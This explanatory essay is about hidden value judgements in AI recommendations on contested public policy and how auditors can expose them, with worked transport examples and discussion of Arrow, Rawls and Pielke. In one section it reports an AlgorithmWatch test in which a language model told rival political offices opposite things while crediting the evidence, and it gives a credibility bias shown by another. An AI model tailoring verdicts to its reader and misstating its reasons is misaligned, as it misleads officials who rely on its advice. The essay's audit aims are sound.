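# Hidden value judgements in AI recommendations for contested political decisions, and how to audit them

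## What an AI recommendation on public policy contains

An AI recommendation on public policy is advice, written or calculated by software, about what a government should do, such as which bus routes to run, which families a child-protection agency should visit first, or how to divide a budget. Much of this advice concerns contested decisions, in which people disagree about the goals as well as the facts. *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support* (2018) observed that public managers rarely have the "settled consensus on ends and means" that some engineers are used to.

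Ranking policy options when people disagree about the goals requires a value judgement, which is a position on what is good, fair or important that evidence alone cannot settle. A value judgement built into an AI system, or into the question someone asks it, is a normative assumption, whether or not anyone stated it. An official who reads the output without noticing the assumption may mistake a political choice for a technical finding.

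### Options, predictions and a ranking

Any recommendation consists of a list of options, predictions about what each option would do, and a judgement about which predicted results are better. *AlphaTransit* (Poudel, Swaminathan and Li, 2026) provides an unusually clear example because it publishes all three parts for a program that designs a bus network for Bloomington.

The options are the roughly 10^82 possible sets of 16 routes on the city's street map. The predictions come from a traffic simulator, which estimates how many people each finished network would carry and how long they would wait and ride. The judgement is a formula that adds points for coverage, passengers carried and well-used buses, and subtracts points for waiting, riding, overlapping routes and fleet size. Each term has a weight that sets how much it counts relative to the others, such as 60 for coverage, 45 for passengers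 carried, 20 for waiting and 10 for riding. Poudel and colleagues chose these weights to balance passengers against the operator, and add that "planners with different goals can set different weights".

Suppose the simulator predicts an average wait of eight minutes. The city can run the buses, time them, find that the real figure is twelve, and correct the simulator. No stopwatch will show how many points a minute of waiting ought to cost. A survey could show how passengers themselves trade waiting against riding, but that is a fact about passengers. Whether the city should follow their average, or give more say to people who have no car, is a further judgement. The philosopher David Hume raised the general problem in the eighteenth century: it is not obvious how statements about what is could ever yield a conclusion about what ought to be. Some premise about what matters has to come from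 somewhere. (An option that beats its rivals on every count anybody cares about escapes the difficulty, but options like that seldom cause a dispute.)

Value judgements also enter a recommendation before the options are ranked. AlphaTransit starts every route at a central hub, so it never scores a network of crosstown lines that skip the centre, and that restriction favours some neighbourhoods. Predictions involve value judgements too. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) examines a research challenge on predicting people's life outcomes. Wrongly concluding that such outcomes are hard to predict could deprive society of some effective policies, while wrongly concluding that they are easy to predict could misdirect public money. Weighing one mistake against the other "inevitably involves value judgments". Still, unlike a ranking, a prediction about waiting times can turn out false once the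 buses run.

### Three kinds of system

Scoring tools rank people or projects, usually because an agency has too little money or staff to serve everyone. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced one at its child-welfare hotline in August 2016 to help call workers decide whether to investigate reports of possible maltreatment. The county holds hundreds of data elements on the people involved, far more than a worker can use systematically, and the tool condenses them into a single score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes the score as the likelihood that the children will suffer "adverse child welfare related outcomes" in the following months. This prediction depends on a value judgement about which outcomes count as adverse. The county's guidelines, which strongly encourage an investigation for the highest scores, also depend on a judgement about how much risk justifies investigating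 a family.

Optimisers, such as AlphaTransit, search a large set of possible plans for the one with the highest score. Boston's public schools used one built by a team from MIT to plan new bus routes and school start times. The consultation reached about 10,000 students, relatives and staff, but according to The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019) it never effectively described how the new start times would change students' schedules. Families found out when the schools released the timetable in December 2017. The optimiser was meant to increase equity, so many of the changes went against better-off families, as MIT Media Lab's *What the Boston School Bus Schedule Can Teach Us About AI* recounts. Angry parents marched on City Hall and the city dropped the plan.

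Developers first train a language model to predict the next word across a very large body of text, mostly from the internet, then train it further to follow instructions and adjust it towards human preferences and safety requirements (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026, *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*). To write an answer, the model calculates a probability for every possible next word fragment, draws one at random according to these probabilities, and repeats. The same question can therefore produce different answers.

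The big difference for an auditor is that a language model has no scoring formula to read. It gives its options, predictions and ranking in one fluent paragraph.

### How governments use them

Advice on policy is still a minority use of AI in government. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, examined 200 government uses of AI in 2025 for *Trends and early lessons from the use of AI*. Most served public services or internal operations, and fewer assisted policymaking, though nearly half aimed to improve decision-making, sense-making or forecasting. The OECD warns that the sample isn't representative. The pattern looks similar in Ireland, where an official paper for ministers found that the public service uses AI mainly to draft, summarise and process documents (reported in The Irish Times, *AI should be catalyst to rethink how Government operates, Ministers told*, 2026).

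Drafting and summarising matter here because a summary of a public consultation determines which objections a minister reads. The British government has had a tool called Consult, which groups consultation responses, and one called Redbox, which summarises policy papers. Redbox had over 6,000 users by the summer of 2025, but the government was winding it down by that October, partly because officials could get commercial chatbots instead. AI use in the civil service is broad. In the 2025 Civil Service People Survey, as reported in Head Topics' *Whitehall AI Survey Reveals Civil Servant Usage Amid Speechwriter Controversy*, 27% of respondents said AI saved them an hour or more a week, and at the Treasury half did.

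Official records probably understate how much ministers use chatbots. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told a newspaper that he often spends one to two hours a day using a chatbot to structure his thoughts. The research group AlgorithmWatch then filed a freedom of information request, and the ministry replied that he had used no chatbots in his role as minister. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* reports both statements.

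Some governments have moved closer to asking AI for the recommendation itself. Japan's Digital Agency is testing a program that drafts answers to lawmakers' questions and includes a "political judgment mode", though officials keep the final say, according to UA.News' *Japan tests AI app for officials' parliamentary responses*. In 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced that an AI system would become an advisory member of its cabinet, as reported in The National's *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member* (2025). In September 2026 the cabinet approved a system of 32 AI advisers that assess each proposal's financial, economic, social and environmental impact and make recommendations. The announcement, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*, promises "faster and more accurate decisions".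 It mentions national priorities but doesn't explain how the advisers weigh a financial gain against an environmental loss, which accurate predictions alone can't settle.

### Four ways to hide a value judgement

The simplest way to hide a value judgement is to leave it out of the text. A briefing that calls one option "the most effective" relies on a choice about which effect matters, but may never name that effect. In British practice, senior officials and ministers question the author of a proposal, partly to bring out the trade-offs. The Institute for Government's *Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence* warns that this questioning can fail when a model writes the first draft. If the official who submits the draft never checked whether it favours some political principles over others, nobody in the room can say whether it does. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026)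 looks for implicit normative frames in the reasons models give when they divide social budgets.

A value judgement can also sit inside a technical choice. AlphaTransit's formula treats a minute of waiting as about 2.7 times as bad as a minute of riding, although its public weights, 20 for waiting and 10 for riding, suggest a ratio of 2 to 1. The formula first divides the average wait by 30 minutes and the average ride by 40, so each minute of waiting adds 20/30, or 0.67 points, to the penalty, and each minute of riding adds 10/40, or 0.25. It also caps both penalties, so increasing the average wait beyond half an hour adds no further penalty. Poudel and colleagues disclose all of this, but it looks like routine technical detail, and a reader who looked only at the weights would misjudge the trade-off.

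Text analysis also requires decisions about how to tidy the results. Leam (2026), in *AI archetypes for policy analysis*, reports on an experiment by Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle of Cambridge, who ran 63 United Nations documents through several kinds of automated analysis. One pipeline sent each document to a language model separately and produced 57 overlapping themes, which the researchers merged into nine using criteria they wrote. Leam writes that "Whoever writes those criteria decides which themes exist", and ministers will not see a theme that disappears in the merger.

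The technical choices had higher stakes in Allegheny County's child welfare tool. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites research concluding that the developers' design decisions were in effect policy choices made without democratic oversight. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) compared the tool's official documents with what researchers had heard from affected families. The process evaluation lists agency staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge as stakeholders. The official documents do not present the families' challenge as a suggestion about the design, even one that the county considered and rejected.

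An AI recommendation can also contain an inaccurate explanation of what produced it. AlgorithmWatch asked a language model to reply to two emails ahead of a German parliamentary hearing on AI regulation. One came from the office of a centre-left politician worried about market concentration, the other from the office of a centre-right politician worried about compliance costs. Both asked what "the evidence most strongly supports". The model wrote to the centre-left office that the case for strong regulation was better supported, and to the centre-right office that the case against sweeping regulation was. It stated medium confidence in both replies.

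The state of the evidence was the same for both, so it cannot explain why the answers differed. The emails differed in the politician's name and the worry expressed, and the test does not show which of these changed the verdict. AlgorithmWatch also did not find a reversal every time it tried a change of this kind. But a faithful explanation names the factors that actually produced the recommendation, so an answer that attributes its verdict to the evidence is not faithful if the verdict depended on the reader.

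The last possibility is that nobody, including the builders, knows the judgement is there. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) reviews tests on moral dilemmas and concludes that language models show structured value preferences, not neutral or random ones. These preferences can arise in training without any engineer writing them down as rules. AlgorithmWatch found an odd example when it had a model rate the same argument for nuclear power under different source names. The argument scored 0.78 out of 1 when attributed to a university economics institute and 0.58 when attributed to a foundation known for opposing nuclear power. The model's stated reason was that such a foundation would be unlikely to argue this way. Many people would instead give extra credit to an argument strong enough to persuade an opponent. Strictly, this is a rule about credibility and not about what is good, but it affects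 whose arguments count, and it is hard to imagine a developer choosing it on purpose.

### How this differs from error and discrimination

Government guidance on chatbots commonly warns officials about false statements and about bias, by which it generally means discrimination against particular groups or views. AlgorithmWatch, which reviewed such guidance in Britain, Germany, Switzerland and the European Union, argues that output can pass checks for both and still be "accurate-but-skewed". For example, every figure in a briefing can be right and its recommendation lawful, while its ranking of the options puts cost ahead of fairness without making that explicit.

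The Allegheny tool illustrates the differences between the three complaints. A score that is too high because of a mistake in the data is a factual error. The complaint about discrimination concerns racial bias. A study cited in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* found such bias in the tool's predicted decisions, and found that call workers reduced it by overriding them. Even if the tool made no data errors and treated every race alike, the county would still have to make a value judgement about how many needless investigations to accept in order to avoid missing one child in danger.

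A ranking rule can also produce unequal results between groups even when the rule itself doesn't discriminate. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, prove this for two common ways of sharing out scarce resources, assuming everyone within a category has an equal chance. Suppose a hundred people apply for 40 places in public housing, and officials class 40 of them as high need and 60 as lower need. Group A has 50 members, 30 of them in the high-need category. Group B also has 50, with 10 in that category. If the high-need category goes first, 60% of group A and 20% of group B get a place. If officials reserve half the places for each category, the figures are about 43% and 37%. Under either rule, people in the same category have the same chance of a place. Moon and Guha show that as places grow scarcer, the ratio between the groups' rates under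 the high-need-first rule can grow without limit. Choosing between the two rules is a value judgement, whether or not a court would object to the gap.

### What an audit would have to show

An audit of hidden value judgements has to state the trade-off specifically enough for somebody to dispute it. A passenger or a bus company can argue with "a minute of waiting counts as much as 2.7 minutes of riding", whereas "the plan promotes accessibility" is too vague to be useful. The audit also has to trace where the trade-off came in and who chose it, if anyone did. With an optimiser, that may only require reading the formula closely. With a language model, an auditor has to work from behaviour, by collecting many answers or by changing one detail of the question at a time. Asking the model for its reasons is not enough, because the reasons it gives can be inaccurate.

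In Boston, many people could accept equity as an aim in the abstract, but families revolted when they saw the start times for particular schools. An audit therefore also has to show who gains and who loses from the value judgement.

Most existing oversight is less demanding. AlgorithmWatch notes that official guidance calls for a "human in the loop" without specifying what that person must do, so skimming and approving the output technically qualifies. AlgorithmWatch's own test question is "whose choices does this reflect?"

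Finally, the audit has to show that the value judgement changed the recommendation. If the same plan ranks first under every set of priorities held by people in the dispute, the hidden assumption did no harm to this decision, though it could affect later ones. If a modest and defensible change in priorities puts another plan first, the choice of priorities determined the recommendation, and whoever has to answer for the decision should make that choice.

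## What "best" means when the goals are disputed

Suppose a city can afford one transport plan. It could charge drivers to enter the centre, turn traffic lanes into bus lanes, or widen the main road. The council compares the plans on travel time, on what they do for poor households and on air quality. Each of these is a criterion, one respect in which the plans differ. Analysts score every plan from 0 to 1 on each criterion, and higher is better. (The numbers are illustrative. Assume that everybody in the city accepts them, so that nothing below turns on a dispute about facts.)

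| Plan | Travel time | Poor households | Air quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congestion charge | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Bus lanes | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Wider road | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

To turn nine scores into one ranking, the council needs an aggregation rule, which is a formula for combining scores on several criteria. The most familiar is the weighted sum:

V(a) = Σ wᵢvᵢ(a) = w₁v₁(a) + w₂v₂(a) + w₃v₃(a)

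Here, a is a plan, vᵢ(a) is its score on criterion i, and wᵢ is the weight on that criterion. The weights add up to 1 and none is negative.

One council member chooses weights of 0.5 for travel time, 0.3 for poor households and 0.2 for air. The congestion charge then scores 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.67, ahead of the bus lanes at 0.61 and the wider road at 0.52. If a colleague swaps the weights on travel time and poor households, the bus lanes score 0.67, the charge 0.53 and the road 0.48.

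The result under equal weights depends on how the analysts drew up the list of criteria, so equal weighting isn't neutral. With air quality as a single criterion, the charge and the bus lanes tie at 0.63 each. If the analysts split air quality into soot and nitrogen dioxide, with the same scores for both, air gets half of the total weight and the charge wins by 0.675 to 0.625.

### What a weight means

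A weight applies to the whole distance from 0 to 1 on a scale, and somebody chose where that scale starts and ends. Weights of 0.5 for travel time and 0.3 for poor households therefore don't show, on their own, that travel time matters more.

Suppose 0 on the travel scale means no time saved and 1 means ten minutes off the average trip. On the household scale, 0 means each poor household loses $200 a year and 1 means it gains $200. The charge therefore saves nine minutes per trip and costs each poor household $120 a year. The bus lanes save five minutes and leave each poor household $120 better off. The wider road saves seven minutes and neither costs poor households money nor saves them any.

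With weights of 0.5 and 0.3, a minute off the average trip adds 0.05 to a plan's total, and a dollar a year for each poor household adds 0.3/400, or 0.00075. The minute therefore counts as much as $67. With the colleague's weights, it counts as much as $24.

Suppose an analyst redraws the travel scale so that 1 means twenty minutes. The plans save as many minutes as before, but their travel scores halve, to 0.45, 0.25 and 0.35. With the weights still at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the bus lanes win by 0.485 to 0.445. The council member could restore the old ranking by doubling the weight on travel time relative to the other two. AlphaTransit's published weights depend on its choice of scales in the same way. If a survey asks residents to rate the importance of travel time from 1 to 10, their answers have no definite meaning unless they know how many minutes are at stake.

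### The rule is a value judgement too

In a weighted sum, a high score on one criterion makes up for a low score on another at a fixed rate. Someone may think that no amount of time saved for commuters excuses serious harm to the poor. Changing the weights doesn't address that objection, because it only changes the rate.

Other rules treat low scores differently. If the council multiplies each plan's three scores, the bus lanes get 0.24, the charge 0.144 and the wider road 0.035. If it ranks the plans by their worst score, the bus lanes come first with 0.5, followed by the charge with 0.2 and the wider road with 0.1. If it compares the plans in pairs and counts the criteria each wins, the charge beats each rival by two to one. None of these rules uses unequal weights, so an auditor who checked only the weights would find nothing to question.

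When scores are multiplied, moving a scale's zero point can also change which plan wins. If the analysts decide that 0 on the household scale stands for a loss of $1,000 instead of $200, the charge's household score rises from 0.2 to 0.73 and the charge wins by 0.53 to 0.28. Stretching a scale doesn't change the ranking, because it shrinks every plan's product by the same factor.

A government faces similar choices when it combines benefits to different people. Das (2022) notes in *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* that AI researchers usually take their objective from economics. They maximise the sum or product of everyone's welfare, or raise the welfare of whoever has least. Real institutions often give priority instead to the person in greatest need, the person who will gain most, or the person who will end up best off. Suppose a support programme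 has one free place, which would raise Ana's welfare from 0.1 to 0.3, Ben's from 0.4 to 0.8 and Cleo's from 0.8 to 0.9. Ana has the greatest need, Ben would gain most, and Cleo would end up best off. Das observes that transplant systems commonly put sicker patients first, even where treating healthier ones earlier might produce better results overall, because people find it harmful to live in a society that could abandon them. Emergency triage gives priority to the patients expected to gain most. Das doesn't think any one principle is right everywhere.

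### Why no weights favour the wider road

No set of weights puts the wider road first, even though neither the charge nor the bus lanes beat it on every criterion. The road is better for poor households than the charge and saves more time than the bus lanes.

To see why, average the scores of the charge and the bus lanes. The result is 0.7 on travel time, 0.5 on poor households and 0.7 on air. The wider road has the same first two scores and only 0.1 on air. So, whatever the weights,

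V(road) = ½[V(charge) + V(buses)] − 0.6w₃

The road's total can never exceed the average of its two rivals' totals, so it can't exceed the higher of the two. At best, it ties with both at 0.62, when travel time has a weight of 0.6, poor households 0.4 and air 0.

But the city can't build half of each rival, so the average isn't a real option. Consider a resident who wants at least six minutes off the average trip and refuses any plan that leaves poor households worse off. The charge would leave poor households worse off, and the bus lanes would save less than six minutes, so the resident chooses the wider road. This view is rational, but it doesn't fit into a weighted sum. An auditor who tried every possible set of weights and reported that "no reasonable priorities favour the road" would be wrong.

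### Rankings with gaps

Sometimes the council can discard a plan without discussing weights. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. A cheaper bus scheme that scored 0.4, 0.7 and 0.6 would be dominated by the full bus lanes, because it would score worse on travel time and poor households and the same on air. But discarding it for that reason assumes the list of criteria is complete, and this list omits price, which is the scheme's only attraction.

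Dominance settles little in a real dispute, since most plans that reach a council do better than their rivals on some goal. The economist Amartya Sen developed a way to rank more options without requiring agreement on exact weights. His method considers every set of weights that reasonable people might hold, and ranks one option above another only if it comes out ahead under all of them. The remaining pairs stay unranked, which makes the result a partial ordering.

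Suppose the reasonable weights are those of the two council members and everything on the straight line between them. Each option's total changes at a constant rate along that line, so checking the two ends is enough. Both members' weights rank the charge and the bus lanes above the wider road, but the members differ on which of the two is better. The partial ordering therefore puts the road last and leaves the other two unranked against each other. If the council allows every possible set of weights, the road is no longer last, because someone who cares only about poor households ranks it above the charge and someone who cares only about speed ranks it above the bus lanes. Deciding which weights are reasonable is therefore another value judgement, though people who can't agree on a single set may well agree that some are absurd.

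A gap in the ranking could mean that nobody has found the right weights yet, or that no right weights exist. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better and they aren't equal either. If the charge and the bus lanes were exactly equal, saving one more second with the charge would make it the better plan. If an extra second, or even a minute, doesn't settle the choice, the two plans weren't equal. In *Hard choices in artificial intelligence*, Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz (2021) extend Chang's idea from one person's choices to groups with different interests and unequal power. They conclude that mathematics alone can't resolve such cases and that the people affected have to deliberate. Software that always returns a complete ranking will still put such options in order.

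### Arrow's theorem

A system could avoid weights by asking residents to rank the plans and then combining their rankings. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a limit on every method of doing this. The theorem applies to three or more options and any finite group of two or more voters. It sets these conditions:

- Whatever rankings the voters submit, the method produces a group ranking that compares every pair of options and is consistent: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
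- If every voter prefers A to B, the group ranking puts A above B.
- The group's order of A and B depends only on how the voters order A and B, and not on where they place anything else.
- There is no dictator, meaning a voter whose every preference between two options becomes the group's, whatever the others want.

No method can meet all of these conditions.

Majority voting can fail to rank the plans consistently. Suppose a commuter prefers the charge to the bus lanes and the bus lanes to the road. A tenant on a low income prefers the bus lanes to the road and the road to the charge. A delivery driver, who hates losing a lane even more than paying the charge, prefers the road to the charge and the charge to the bus lanes. Two of the three prefer the charge to the bus lanes, two prefer the bus lanes to the road, and two prefer the road to the charge. Whichever plan the city chooses, a majority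 would have preferred a particular alternative. If the council votes on two plans and then puts the winner against the third, the plan held back for the last vote always wins, so whoever sets the order of votes can choose the result.

Scoring the plans with points doesn't solve the problem. If a first place earns two points and a second place earns one, all three plans get three points. If every voter then moved the road to last place but kept the charge and the bus lanes in the same order, the charge would lead the bus lanes by five points to four. A change in the voters' views of the road would have changed how the group ranks the other two plans, which breaks the third condition.

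Arrow's theorem doesn't show that group decisions are impossible or that every voting system is equally bad. It rules out a method that uses only people's rankings, handles every possible combination of them, and always delivers a full ranking on those terms. Giving up any part of this opens a way out. A partial ordering that ranks only what all voters agree on meets every condition except completeness. Majority cycles also can't occur if the options lie along a line, such as cheap to expensive, and each voter likes options less the further they are from a favourite. (An even split can still produce a tie.)

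The weighted sum avoids Arrow's result by counting how much better one plan is than another, but this works only if people's gains and losses are measured on a common scale. Sen proved in 1970 that Arrow's result still holds when a method measures how strongly each person feels but can't compare those strengths between people. Comparing the tenant's $120 with the commuter's nine minutes requires a value judgement. So when a tool reads ten thousand consultation responses and reports what residents want overall, an auditor can ask which of Arrow's conditions it dropped or what scale it used to compare people.

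### Conditional recommendations

An adviser can be useful without choosing the weights by making a conditional recommendation, such as "if you give these goals these weights, choose this option". In the city, the charge scores 0.4 higher than the bus lanes on travel time and 0.2 higher on air, but 0.6 lower on poor households. It therefore has the higher total score whenever 0.4w₁ + 0.2w₃ is greater than 0.6w₂. If air keeps its weight of 0.2, the bus lanes score higher once the weight on poor households rises above 0.36.

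The council should introduce the charge if it values a minute off the average trip more than about $49 a year for each poor household, and build the bus lanes if it values the minute less. Anyone who accepts the scores can check this by arithmetic. This is more informative than "it depends on your priorities" because the council can see which priority matters and at what value the recommendation changes.

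The advice still depends on the choice of criteria, the weight given to air and the decision to add up the scores, and an honest version mentions all of these. That takes a sentence when there are three criteria, but with thirty it may take a report too long for anyone to read. Working out how far the weights could move before the answer changed, and learning what weights people actually hold, are separate practical problems.

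### Looking for the right answer

Some people would object that this approach is too timid. If one ranking of the plans is morally correct, an adviser should try to find it. Majority support for slavery didn't make it right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* describes a related worry about leaving contested truths out of political arguments. If sinners really do go to hell, a principle that permits sin because citizens disagree about hell is mistaken.

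The losing side has no reason to trust the adviser's moral judgement over its own. Schroeder, in *The Limits of Democratizing Science*, points out that scientists typically get little training in ethical or political values and have no clear claim to expertise in them. Letting scientists overrule the public whenever they see a grave moral error wouldn't work well, because they would disagree about which errors are grave and their personal values would end up shaping the results. A language model that advises many cities might overrule the public more uniformly, but that doesn't give it any more authority.

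A defender can rightly reply that every position rests on moral claims, including the view that elected officials should decide or that citizens deserve reasons they can accept. But people can agree on "citizens are equals" much more easily than on "a minute is worth $67". Moral truth gives an adviser better grounds for excluding a few weights than for picking one set.

### Using the public's weights

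Schroeder proposes in *Democratic Values* that scientists who can't avoid a value judgement should use the values of the public or its representatives. The argument begins with the limits of disclosure. A large 1996 study of global health attributed 10.5% of the world's disease burden to psychiatric conditions. The study gave less weight to future health losses than to present ones, and more weight to losses in the middle years of life than to losses in infancy or old age. Without those two weightings, the figure was 5.6%.

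The study acknowledged both choices and published the alternative figure. Yet Schroeder identifies more than ten value choices that made a real difference to the study, and a non-expert has almost no chance of working out how they interact, so disclosure is little more than a warning. If the study had used the public's values, ordinary readers would have had better grounds for relying on the result without tracing every step. On this view, an AI adviser should ask the council for its weights and apply them.

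But the public may hold repugnant values. Schroeder imagines a public that wants researchers to doubt black patients' reports of pain but accept white patients' at face value. An adviser who must follow those values is complicit in the harm, but one who may refuse whenever they disagree isn't deferring to the public.

Schroeder's answer depends on the kind of mistake a majority makes, not its size. Majorities have authority because democracy treats citizens as equals, so they have no authority to adopt values that deny equality. An adviser should therefore refuse to give black residents' journeys less weight, but should accept a low weight on air quality even if it seems foolish. This answer is convincing for values that openly rank people, but less helpful for a low weight on poor households, which explicitly demeans no one but may still hurt one group badly.

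Schroeder sets aside cases in which the public can't agree, and contested decisions are such cases. Elected officials have the authority to decide anyway, which is a good reason to prefer their weights to those from an opinion poll. But the nine members of a council may each weigh the goals differently. They have to bargain or vote to settle on one set of weights, and an adviser that averages their weights without telling them makes that choice for them.

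### Reasons that everyone could accept

Rawls (1997), in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, starts from the fact that free people will go on disagreeing about religion and philosophy. When they use state power over one another, they owe each other reasons that meet what Rawls calls the criterion of reciprocity. Under this criterion, people may propose terms only if they believe their fellow citizens could reasonably agree to them as free equals, without being dominated or manipulated.

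This restricts reasons more than conclusions. Rawls discusses a debate of 1784–85 about establishing the Anglican Church in Virginia. Patrick Henry argued that Christian teaching improved morals and kept the peace. James Madison answered that public order didn't need an established church, and could point to Pennsylvania, which prospered without one. Both sides argued almost entirely from political values that other citizens could share. In the transport dispute, "a life without cars is spiritually higher" would not count as a public reason. "Poor households need an affordable way to get to work" and "people should spend less of their lives in traffic" would both count, so the council would still have to choose between two plans, each with a good reason behind it.

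Critics call this incompleteness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes questions on which public reasons support several answers from questions on which they support none. Rawls accepts that reasonable people will order the same political values differently. He thinks each should vote for the ordering they sincerely find most reasonable, and that the result is then legitimate and binding, though not necessarily correct. Where public reasons support no answer, defenders suggest postponing the decision, finding a compromise or even drawing lots. This is a decent reply for citizens, but it doesn't tell an adviser, who has no vote, which plan to recommend.

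The philosopher Joseph Raz questions who the accepting citizens are meant to be. He argues that hardly any principle will satisfy all actual citizens, while the agreement of idealised citizens, who reason well and hold decent values, adds nothing to the claim that the principle is sound. One reply is that public reason was never meant as a substitute for actual consent. Still, a developer who trains a model to offer only "reasons all reasonable people could accept" has to define who is reasonable, which is a large value judgement.

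Rawls also limits the idea to constitutional essentials and matters of basic justice, when judges, officials and candidates debate them, so most decisions about bus lanes fall outside its scope. The idea is more useful to an AI adviser for screening the reasons in an official's draft than for ranking plans.

Philosophers also dispute the filter itself. Some hold that a policy is justified if each citizen has a sufficient reason for it, even if no two citizens share a reason. On that view, a model could properly defend the bus lanes to one office on grounds of fairness and to another on grounds of cost. Rawls disagrees because he holds that justifying a policy to one group after another doesn't give citizens a shared basis for it. Neither side would excuse a model for giving two offices opposite verdicts on the same evidence, as AlgorithmWatch found one did.

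### Mapping the options

In *Four idealized roles of science in policy and politics*, the opening chapter of *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Pielke imagines a visitor who asks a local expert where to have dinner. A "pure scientist" hands over the official dietary guidelines. An "issue advocate" steers the visitor to one restaurant. An "honest broker" sets out what is available and lets the visitor choose. *Devaluing Science*, in The New Atlantis, quotes a definition of the broker as someone who tries to "expand (or at least clarify) the scope of choice" so that decision-makers can narrow it by their own values.

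Pielke accepts open advocacy, which a democracy needs, but objects to what *Making sense of science in policy and politics* calls the stealth issue advocate, who presents a preference as if it were a scientific conclusion. A model that calls the congestion charge "the evidence-based option" has the same effect, whether or not anybody intended it.

Edenhofer and Kowarsch (2015), in *Cartography of pathways*, want advisers to do more than list the options. Their "pragmatic-enlightened model" draws on the philosopher John Dewey, who held that people can't judge goals separately from the means of reaching them. Suppose a government taxes carbon and subsidises renewable energy to keep global warming below 2°C at the lowest cost. The cheapest route may rely heavily on energy crops, which can push up food prices, and clearing land for them can release more greenhouse gases. The government then adds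 food security to its goals and may even reconsider the 2°C target. In their model, experts and the people affected therefore explore several routes together, each tied to a different political outlook, and publish the consequences and value judgements. Politicians decide after a public debate, and researchers later check what happened.

In the city's case, an adviser taking this approach would treat the charge's poor score on households as a reason to redesign it. A rebate of just over $112 a year for each poor household would raise that score from 0.2 to above 0.48. If revenue from the charge can cover the rebate, and traffic and air stay as predicted, the charge then ranks first under both council members' weights. The council could agree on a plan while still disagreeing about what matters most. An adviser who accepted the three plans as given and argued only about weights would not have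 found this option.

The obvious weakness is that someone has to draw the map and decide which options it shows. Edenhofer and Kowarsch themselves quote the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider's remark that "definition of the alternatives is the supreme instrument of power". *Climate science advice and values* (2024), a university thesis, argues that giving politicians the final choice doesn't remove the experts' values, because those values enter at each step of the analysis. *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans*, an essay from 4S, a scholarly society that studies science and technology, takes up the political scientist Charles Lindblom's view that all analysis serves some constituency. Lindblom preferred "thoughtful partisans", analysts who recognise which interests they serve and try to help solve the common problem.

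Edenhofer and Kowarsch answer that politicians and other affected groups should help to choose the routes, and that the routes should reflect opposing outlooks. This makes a biased map less likely but doesn't rule it out. The thesis also recommends more participation, so the disagreement is partly about how much the model can be expected to achieve. When a map comes with its value premises attached, opponents can at least challenge specific premises, which they can't do with a single recommendation.

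Advisers who make maps can still take responsibility for their scientific judgements, despite another complaint that mapmaking lets them dodge it. Frisch (2020), in *Uncertainties, Values, and Climate Targets*, defends a "no-passing-the-buck" principle against scientists who hedge when they ought to offer a judgement. The principle concerns scientific judgement, so an adviser can satisfy it by committing to a forecast of nine minutes saved and $120 lost, and still let the council decide how much money a minute is worth.

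For contested decisions, it seems best by default for the adviser to supply forecasts, new options and conditional recommendations, and for elected officials to choose the weights, within limits set by equal citizenship. The adviser's job is hard. Pielke thinks individuals rarely manage honest brokering in a heated dispute, because everyone has biases and nobody knows everything relevant, and he recommends leaving it to committees. Asking one language model the same question ten times doesn't create a committee, because all ten answers come from the same training.

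## How the question put to the system settles part of the answer

Before a council compares three transport plans, its analysts have picked the plans, decided what to forecast and how to measure it, and chosen how many years to count. Any of these choices can change which plan ranks first. A city that uses an AI system makes the same choices when somebody writes the formula or types the question, which may take five minutes.

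### Setting up the comparison

The two council members disagreed about whether the congestion charge or the bus lanes were the better option. Suppose an analyst leaves the charge off the list because the mayor thinks voters hate it. The bus lanes then beat the wider road under both members' weights, by 0.61 to 0.52 and by 0.67 to 0.48. A briefing could truthfully report that the bus lanes are best under either set of priorities, and the council would not learn that the two sets favour different options when the charge is included.

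Someone also has to decide what to predict. The analysts scored each plan's effect on poor households by the change in their yearly costs. They could instead have predicted how many jobs a person without a car can reach in 45 minutes. Cheap but slow buses do well on the first measure and badly on the second, so whoever chooses the measure also decides what counts as helping a poor household.

A proxy is a measurable quantity used in place of the thing that matters, and a poor one can reverse a result. Suppose the city measures travel time with road sensors that count vehicles. On one street, a new bus lane delays 40 drivers by two minutes each and saves three minutes for a bus carrying 60 people. The average journey gets one minute faster per person but almost two minutes slower per vehicle, because the bus counts as only one vehicle.

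*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined software that American health systems used to select patients for extra care. The software predicted each patient's medical costs as a proxy for future illness. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. Removing that difference in illness would have raised the Black share of the patients selected automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. The software predicted costs reasonably well, so testing the accuracy of those predictions would not have exposed the problem.

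The question can also settle whose welfare counts. Suppose the bus lanes save each of 100,000 residents five minutes and delay each of 60,000 drivers who live outside the city by nine minutes. Residents save 500,000 minutes in total, while the outside drivers lose 540,000. The council answers to residents, which is a respectable reason to count only them, but a regional government that answers to both groups would reach the opposite conclusion from the same traffic model.

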